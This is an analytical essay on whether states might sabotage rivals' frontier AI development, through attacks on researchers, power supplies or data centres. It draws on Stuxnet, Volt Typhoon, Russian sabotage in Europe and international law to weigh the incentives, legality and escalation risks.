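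Anthropic has received threats but has had no comparable attack. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising. It said that on 15 April a man entered Anthropic's offices and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic now routinely tells police about threats. In one case, a man had told Claude, the company's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He told a newspaper that he had been joking.

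In another case, police in South Korea visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and found nothing dangerous (Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026)). Employees have to live with such threats, but threats are a poor measure of danger, since most people who make them never act and some who act give no warning. A company that reports more threats to the police will also appear to receive more.

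People who don't work in AI have also been attacked. In April somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in the same article that voters in a town near St Louis voted out every council incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data centre. Their legal action influenced AI construction more than the shooting did.

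None of these incidents is known to have delayed a model or caused a researcher to quit. They are a poor test of what a state could do, because the people involved mostly acted alone and drew attention to themselves. A state would have more patience and money, and would probably rather work through a frightened or cooperative insider than attack publicly. Private violence could still affect relations between states if investigators suspected the wrong culprit. They might suspect a foreign government of burning an engineer's house when a local man with a grievance did it, or the reverse, particularly as some states use criminals as proxies.

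### The law and morality of targeting researchers

In peacetime, killing a researcher is murder under the law of the country where it happens. If a foreign state is responsible, the killing also violates the victim's right to life and the other country's sovereignty. Threatening someone, or imprisoning their parents to make them cooperate, violates human rights too. American presidents have banned assassination by government employees since 1976, but lawyers for later administrations have argued that killing in self-defence doesn't count as assassination. Wellerstein thinks most people would still call it that.

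An attacker has more legal freedom in war than in peacetime, though less than some governments have claimed. Armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians who aren't taking a direct part in the fighting, or threaten violence mainly to spread terror among civilians. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated scientific research and weapons design as part of the general war effort, which doesn't make a civilian a lawful target. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this should hold in extreme cases, such as the people who built nuclear weapons during the Second World War. A government that wanted to attack AI researchers would probably argue that they were such a case. That would be hard to justify for people who mostly work on commercial products, even if an army later uses those products.

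Attackers also kill people they did not target. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the 2025 attacks killed many relatives of Iranian scientists, as well as a prominent AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

Hecker and Milani consider such threats morally indefensible, whoever makes them. They argue that killing scientists damages the free exchange of ideas and removes people whose international cooperation is needed to reduce nuclear danger. The same is true in AI, where many researchers at the leading companies work on safety and employees have been an important source of warnings about what their companies are building. Attackers can't tell from a job title who is arguing for caution inside the company.

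Believing that superintelligence will kill everyone does not justify killing a researcher, even if the belief makes these objections seem trivial. The fear is not a fringe opinion. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and that he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. But killing a researcher would cause a certain death for a very doubtful benefit, because competitors have similar methods, colleagues can continue the work, and AI systems do more of it every month. If sincere fear of a catastrophe justified killing, it would also justify killing by people who believe that slowing AI will cause millions of deaths by delaying medical cures.

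Tobey expected governments to ignore law and morality when they believed their country's existence was at stake and saw no diplomatic or military alternative. Supporters of MAIM think superintelligence would make states fear for their existence in this way. Making sure that states have other options would therefore probably protect researchers better than relying on law and morality.

### The evidence on backlash

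Iran's response to the killing of Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 is the best-documented example of backlash. Within days, its parliament passed a law to end the extra access Iran had been giving International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The government ended that access in February 2021, which Krzyzaniak had thought highly unlikely. It had started enriching uranium to 20 per cent the month before, as the same law required. The killing was not the only cause, since Iran was also angry about American sanctions and wanted something to bargain with. But it gave hardliners an opportunity to act, and outsiders could no longer monitor part of the programme that the attackers wanted to stop.

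The inspectors had already lost access to people. They had wanted for years to interview Fakhrizadeh about suspected weapons research, but Iranian officials refused, saying that meeting inspectors could get him killed. Krzyzaniak quotes Tobey, who compares an inspection to a mosaic and says that inspectors who can't talk to individuals are missing half the tiles. A verified halt to AI development, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would face the same problem, because a country whose researchers had been attacked would be much less willing to identify them to foreign inspectors.

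The foreign policy writer Max Boot argued after Fakhrizadeh's death that the assassinations of 2010 to 2012 had helped push Iran into negotiations, and Iran did sign an agreement to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. Krzyzaniak rejects this reading. The killings were one pressure among many, alongside sanctions and Stuxnet, so neither the agreement nor Iran's later enrichment shows whether they worked. Jordan and Whitlark are also cautious, warning that dead scientists may become martyrs and that public support for the government may grow, which could let it put more effort into the programme.

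An attack on AI researchers might produce a stronger reaction than the attacks in Iran did. The United States and China are far better able to retaliate than Iran, and both could respond by spending more on AI. Companies would move staff into guarded sites, and governments would have a reason to take control of the research. People who lawfully oppose AI or data centres would probably come under more suspicion.

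Wellerstein worried most that others would copy the method. Car bombs spread quickly after the first groups showed that they worked. He asked in 2012 what would happen if bombs started going off around American weapons laboratories. If killing AI researchers became normal, they would be more exposed than weapons scientists, because most of them work for ordinary companies, speak at public conferences and put their names on their papers. This is true in Beijing and Hangzhou as well as in San Francisco, so a government that began such a campaign would endanger its own researchers.

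## Whether sabotage would stay short of war

A government that attacks a rival's power supply or staff usually hopes to slow the rival without starting a war. Whether it avoids war depends mainly on whether the victim identifies the attacker and how the victim responds.

### The attacker's calculation

A simple inequality describes the choice. Let B be the expected value of the delay, after allowing for the chance that the attack fails. Let C be the direct cost of the operation, p the chance that the victim attributes it, and R what the attacker would lose through retaliation. Sabotage attracts a state when

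B > C + pR.

Sabotage often has a low direct cost. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer define it in *Sand in the gears* (2025) as using friction, the ordinary faults and quarrels that slow every organisation, to degrade a system from within. A small investment can have a large effect because the victim loses time looking for the cause and its staff start to distrust their machines and each other.

Doubt about the culprit lowers p and can also lower R. Rovner and colleagues point out that a government may prefer to let the attacker keep denying responsibility, because a public accusation would put its own leaders under pressure to act. The attacker can also end a series of small operations after any one of them and see how the victim reacts, which is much harder to do with an invasion.

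According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), fear of waiting will drive states to sabotage. That fear may also lead a leader to accept a risk of retaliation that would have seemed absurd a year earlier.

The main reason for restraint is the risk of retaliation, which could be catastrophic between nuclear powers. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American government declined in 2022 to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear ways to do strategic damage.

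Exposure harms the attacker even if the victim doesn't retaliate. Once the victim finds an intruder in its networks, it can fix the weakness, and the attacker loses a source of intelligence as well as a means of sabotage. Intelligence officers who have spent years gaining access to an AI company would probably object to giving it up for a few weeks' delay.

The attacker would also share some of the economic losses. China and the United States still trade hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year, and a fall in American technology shares after an attack would hurt investors and suppliers throughout Asia.

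A country that hopes to catch up by copying the leader has less to gain from delaying it. If the country can reproduce the leader's methods or steal its models within months, sabotage would interrupt work it expects to benefit from. Delaney lists this among the reasons for China to hold back, but adds that China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same models.

### Why a longer campaign is harder to hide

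If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of tracing any one operation to the state behind it, and learn nothing from one case that helps with the next, their chance of tracing at least one of n operations is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41 per cent for five operations, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for 20. The true chance would rise faster, because investigators compare cases.

Scale and speed also increase the risk. Rovner and colleagues describe a trade-off in which operations large enough to matter are likely to be discovered, while those small enough to stay secret rarely achieve much. The friction that sabotage causes builds up slowly, and an attacker who hurries is easier to catch. In a crisis, defenders check their systems more carefully and set up alternatives. This is a problem for MAIM, in which a state would turn to serious sabotage when its rival seemed close to superintelligence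 and was presumably most alert.

The inequality can show when a campaign should end. Suppose the attacker spends 1 unit on each operation, has a 10% chance of being identified each time, and would lose 60 to retaliation. If the first operation causes a delay worth 10, it is worthwhile, because the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 7. A second operation would add nine percentage points to the chance of attribution, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.09 × 60, or 6.4. If the victim has improved its defences and the second delay is worth only 5, the attacker should stop.

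If the victim has already named the attacker and retaliated, and has no further penalty to impose, the attacker loses only 1 from the next operation and still gains 5. A state that has already been punished for sabotage therefore has less reason to stop than one that is still hiding, unless each new attack brings a new punishment.

Innocent governments can also be blamed. In one of Rovner and colleagues' examples, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval dockyards during the American War of Independence, and alarmed officers became convinced that a large, well-directed gang was responsible. After a train crash killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the broken track. The risk of blame restrains a government only to the extent that an attack would increase that risk, so a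 government that expects rivals to accuse it after every blackout has less to lose by causing one.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment by an American superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down.

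The first two multiply to 42 per cent and all three to about 25 per cent, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes a six-month delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes a six-month delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

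Delaney's definition of the 42 per cent covers only attacks that cause the delay, so it would be a mistake to reduce the figure to allow for attacks that fail. On these figures, the chance that China attempts some sabotage must be higher than 42 per cent, because the table counts failed attacks and those that cause shorter delays in the second row or, if China has other motives, in the first.

The 42 per cent is also not a forecast of limited sabotage, because the attacks that Delaney considers range from hacking to the use of nuclear weapons. It would be hard to cause a six-month delay with the milder ones. Suppose a country's compute was doubling every ten months and a single attack destroyed 90 per cent of it. If new compute still arrived on schedule, even that loss would delay a capability that needs twice the present amount by less than six months. A deniable attack could cause a six-month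 delay if it frightened investors or held up new data centres for long enough, but the attacker could not count on that.

If the second estimate covered only attacks that stayed well short of war, it should probably be much lower. At 20 per cent, for example, the chance of a six-month delay would fall from 42 to 14 per cent. Sabotage mild enough to stay limited is therefore unlikely to achieve what Delaney's China wants, and China would have to choose between accepting a small delay and doing something more dangerous.

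The 17 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of war, either, because the United States could refuse to back down without going to war. It could impose sanctions, carry out sabotage of its own, or move its projects to better-protected sites. Delaney adds that if a war over Taiwan had already begun, attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish, which would change the figures.

### Stuxnet

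Stuxnet was malware meant to slow Iran's uranium enrichment by damaging its centrifuges without revealing the attack. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had created it. Neither government has formally admitted this.

Iran didn't respond to Stuxnet with military force. It invested in its own hackers, and American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013. These attacks may have been partly retaliation for Stuxnet, though Iran was also angry about sanctions. The secrecy and the lack of casualties probably helped keep the conflict limited. Iran also had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, so its restraint is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond.

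Stuxnet had only a small effect on Iran's nuclear programme. According to Rovner and colleagues, Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose during the attack. They think sabotage works best in support of other measures, such as the sanctions and negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Bahrami and colleagues add that Stuxnet did not need to break particular centrifuges on a particular date. A state that wanted to stop an AI project just before a breakthrough would need much better timing.

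The later history is less reassuring. In April 2021 an explosion cut power to the same enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, the closest it had come to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Over 15 years the attackers had moved from malware to explosives to air strikes as each milder measure failed to end the programme, though Stuxnet did not cause the 2025 war. Supporters of MAIM expect states to escalate in the same way, but hope that the first few steps will be enough.

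### Volt Typhoon

The intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, are the closest known case to Chinese sabotage of American electricity. Microsoft, which named the group, and several Western governments exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

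China publicly denied this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had been less firm in a private meeting in Geneva, where they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. American officials took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning.

The United States responded to Volt Typhoon with public accusations, technical advice to operators, and a court-authorised operation to remove the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. It did not retaliate militarily. But nobody has publicly linked a blackout to Volt Typhoon, so this shows how the United States responded to preparations for sabotage rather than to sabotage itself. The case also has no known connection with AI.

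The case still affects the inequality. It suggests that China might be able to disrupt some American infrastructure with modest extra effort, because it has already done much of the preparation. But the publicity has also made China an obvious suspect. If hackers cut power to a large AI site, many Americans would blame China before anyone had examined the evidence.

They might also think a war was starting. Bahrami and colleagues note that Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela, and that Russian cyberattacks accompanied the invasion of Georgia in 2008. Israel's exploding pagers, which killed and injured members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah in September 2024, helped Israeli forces when they invaded Lebanon soon afterwards. A government that remembers these cases has good reason to put its armed forces on alert after an unexplained blackout.

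Sabotage is more likely to lead to war if the two sides think about AI differently. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence can slow AI without escalation only if states share some beliefs, including the belief that their rivals see advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. An American president who saw AI as an ordinary commercial product would be unlikely to understand an attack on a data centre as a frightened attempt to prevent a catastrophe.

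### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia's campaign in Europe provides the most evidence about repeated sabotage between states that are not openly at war. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British research organisation, wrote in *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that the campaign aimed to destabilise European governments, reduce public support for Ukraine, and weaken the ability of NATO and the European Union to respond to Russian aggression. Russia denies waging such a campaign.

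Sabotage incidents that the IISS links to Russian intelligence rose by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11. The percentages given for both types imply that all recorded incidents, including those that were not sabotage, fell from roughly 100 to 90. Russia seems to have acted less often overall but used violence more often. Attacks on energy made up only 7 per cent of incidents that year, compared with 28 per cent for the defence industry and 22 per cent for transport.

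Russia now relies mostly on proxies, people outside its intelligence services who carry out attacks for it. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, cites figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Most of the proxies are unskilled, and many are criminals or vulnerable people recruited online. Some don't know who they are working for or what is in the parcel they are carrying.

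Proxies slow attribution but do not prevent it. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, and German authorities made it safe. Four weeks later Germany blamed Russia, as Moulson (2026) reports in *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*. Investigators recognised the drone's configuration, parts, explosive and detonator from earlier Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine, and intelligence pointed to people acting for the Russian state. Moscow said Germany had presented no serious evidence.

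Investigators can also work their way up a criminal network. After an arson attack on a Starlink satellite internet station in Poland in autumn 2026, German police made several arrests, Turkey detained 85 members of a gang, and Lithuanian police linked the group to similar fires in three countries, according to headlines in The Insider. It is easier for a government to blame another state than to win a conviction, though. Britain's offence of sabotage requires a link to a foreign power, which Rovner and colleagues expect to be hard to prove when the evidence is an unexplained fire or breakdown.

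European governments have responded to the attacks without military force. Germany closed a Russian consulate and a cultural centre, proposed more sanctions and tightened entry controls. Its foreign minister said the country could react more strongly at any time but did not need to yet. In November Estonia decided to close all its border crossings with Russia after a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer.

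The IISS concludes that Russia has not achieved its main aim, because European governments still support Ukraine and have rearmed. European defence spending rose by about 12 per cent in 2024 and again in 2025. An attack on an AI programme might similarly lead the victim to spend more on it.

Europe has not deterred Russia either, although attacks did seem to fall in early 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites a count of only four acts of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of the year. It says Western countermeasures were probably part of the reason, but that this is hard to prove. The IISS, which counts a wider range of activity, recorded 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025. Because the counts differ so much, it is hard to tell whether any particular response has worked.

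By late 2026 many analysts thought the response was too weak. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, describes Russia as increasingly emboldened and urges Europe to penalise it as well as improve its own resilience. Chatham House's *Europe still isn't ready for grey zone warfare* (2026) argues that governments should first get better at identifying the perpetrators. The analysts' concern fits the inequality, because the European Union has already imposed almost two dozen packages of sanctions on Russia, covering roughly 3,000 people and organisations. Another accusation therefore harms Moscow little unless it brings a new kind of penalty.

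The campaign has not led to war between Russia and NATO, but it has become more dangerous. Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer told Cole that signs of lethal intent were increasing. The firm also expects proxies to intimidate executives of small European defence companies. Such intimidation would be a closer precedent for a state campaign against AI staff than the attacks by individuals in San Francisco. The IISS has warned of a possible mass-casualty attack, according to The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026).

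NATO members have not agreed on how much sabotage they would tolerate. Article 5 of the alliance's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but in September there was no consensus on invoking it over sabotage, according to UNN's *У НАТО заговорили про статтю 5 через російські гібридні атаки*. On 1 December a senior NATO official said that Russian attacks could lead to its use if they crossed a critical line (BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО*). Critics of MAIM raise the same problem with red lines. The peace has also depended partly on luck. If the Leipzig drone had exploded and killed an aircraft's crew, closing a consulate might not have seemed enough of a response.

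### When sabotage breaks international law

International law lets a victim respond more forcefully as an attack crosses each of several thresholds. In early 2024, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen explained in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* how these thresholds apply to cyber sabotage of China's AI development. They found that no rule prohibits all cyber sabotage, just as none prohibits all spying.

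Sabotage becomes a prohibited intervention if it coerces a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Secretly corrupting a company's training data so that its model performs badly might not qualify, because it doesn't force the government to do anything. Repeated attacks meant to make a government abandon its AI programme would be much closer to coercion. Some governments regard any serious interference with computers on their territory as a violation of sovereignty, but others, including Britain, don't accept that there is a separate rule against such interference.

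The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except with the consent of the state concerned, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. Blowing up a power station would clearly be a use of force. Lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its scale and effects, so one that destroyed generators or killed hospital patients would probably count as one, but a brief power cut might not. Many commentators think Stuxnet was a use of force, yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. Governments may find the uncertainty useful, because a victim that calls an incident a use of force will face demands to respond accordingly.

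A state that suffers an armed attack may legally defend itself by force if its response is necessary and proportionate. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, but the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. An American government could therefore claim a legal right to strike back after sabotage that most other states would consider too minor to justify force.

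Using proxies makes sabotage harder to attribute to a state legally, as well as harder to investigate. Under the International Court of Justice's 1986 test, a state is responsible for a private group's acts if the state had effective control of the operation. Giving the group money and weapons isn't enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defence. This has little legal support because self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would qualify as one, and the same reasoning would apply if China claimed self-defence against an American company. They were writing about AI in general, and a state might argue that superintelligence is different. The state would still have to show that the builder was about to attack with the system, and building a powerful technology isn't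 normally evidence of that.

### The law of war and the Gulf strikes

The law of armed conflict covered the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain started an international armed conflict with each of them, whatever Iran thought of the American bases there. A missile strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime would also create an armed conflict in law, even if the attacker meant it as a single limited act.

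In such a conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. A data centre becomes one if its present or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that processed intelligence or ran military AI would qualify. A contract between the owner and the armed forces would not be enough, because the data centre itself has to serve the military.

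No public evidence shows that any country's armed forces were using the sites that Iran hit, and the Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on American bases. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian when in doubt. The attacker also has to settle the question before it attacks, so it does not help Iran's case that its state media said the strikes were meant to find out how the centres supported the enemy. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that outsiders know too little to judge definitively.

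Even a lawful target may not be attacked if the harm to civilians would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective and that the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker should count that loss. On either view, the attacker doesn't have to count trouble with a banking app but does have to count foreseeable deaths from the loss of medical services.

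These rules would give a state little legal justification for destroying a frontier training site. Just Security notes that having trained a military model in the past does not make a data centre a target. If the site were training a general-purpose model that an army might one day use, its contribution to military action would probably be too speculative to make it one. A government could strengthen the legal protection of its civilian sites by keeping military work out of them. The United States and China would both find that harder as their armed forces came to depend on commercial AI.

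### How the incentives differ between states

Most writers have China in mind as the saboteur. It has capable hackers and would have a great deal to lose if the United States alone had superintelligence. But it also has more to protect than Russia does, because it trades heavily with the West and its AI developers are close enough to the leading ones to benefit from copying them. As long as Chinese leaders think their country can stay close, espionage probably serves them better than sabotage. Their incentives would change if the American lead began to grow quickly, or if they came to share the belief that AI research will soon speed itself up.

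The United States has less to gain from sabotage while it is ahead. It can slow China with export controls on chips, which are legal and much less likely to provoke retaliation. It also has more large data centres to lose in an exchange of attacks. But Corn and Jensen, who say they are not advocating sabotage, conclude that international law would leave some forms of it open to American policymakers. If China took the lead, the United States would fear waiting, as people now say Beijing does.

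Russia is a more plausible saboteur than its small role in AI suggests. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. A general delay would set back little AI progress in Russia, and Western governments have already imposed many of the penalties they would normally threaten. But most large AI sites are in the United States, where Russia's European proxies are of little use. Russia has also been unwilling to risk open war with NATO even over Ukraine, which currently matters more to it than AI.

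Smaller powers vary more. North Korea has skilled hackers and few economic ties to lose, but it would gain little from delaying a race it can't win, and it mostly uses its hackers to steal money. Iran has shown that it will hit data centres when it is already being bombed and so has less to fear from retaliation. Chatham House reports that Iran is also intensifying its grey-zone attacks in Britain and the rest of Europe. American allies might privately welcome a slower race, but they depend on the United States for security and AI, and would risk losing both if they were caught.

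When several states could have carried out an act of sabotage, the victim might go to war with the wrong one. If Russia disabled an American AI project during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might blame China. Cold War nuclear strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that a third party starts between two others. The usual versions of MAIM involve two rivals and include little about this danger. Because of it, even a state that never intends to attack has a reason to help its rival investigate sabotage.

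### Whether it has already happened

No public evidence shows that any state has sabotaged a rival's frontier AI development to slow it. The precedents in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* all concern nuclear programmes. Iran and Ukraine damaged data centres in wars over other matters. Volt Typhoon had no known link to AI, and the people accused of violence against AI companies in 2026 have no known link to a foreign government.

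The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful covert operation might look like a disappointing training run or a faulty cooling system, both of which are common even without sabotage. A company that suspected an attack might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, and its government might do the same to protect its sources or avoid having to respond. A large campaign is easier to rule out because repeated attacks that seriously delayed a leading developer would be hard to hide from its staff, customers and competitors, and none of them has reported one.
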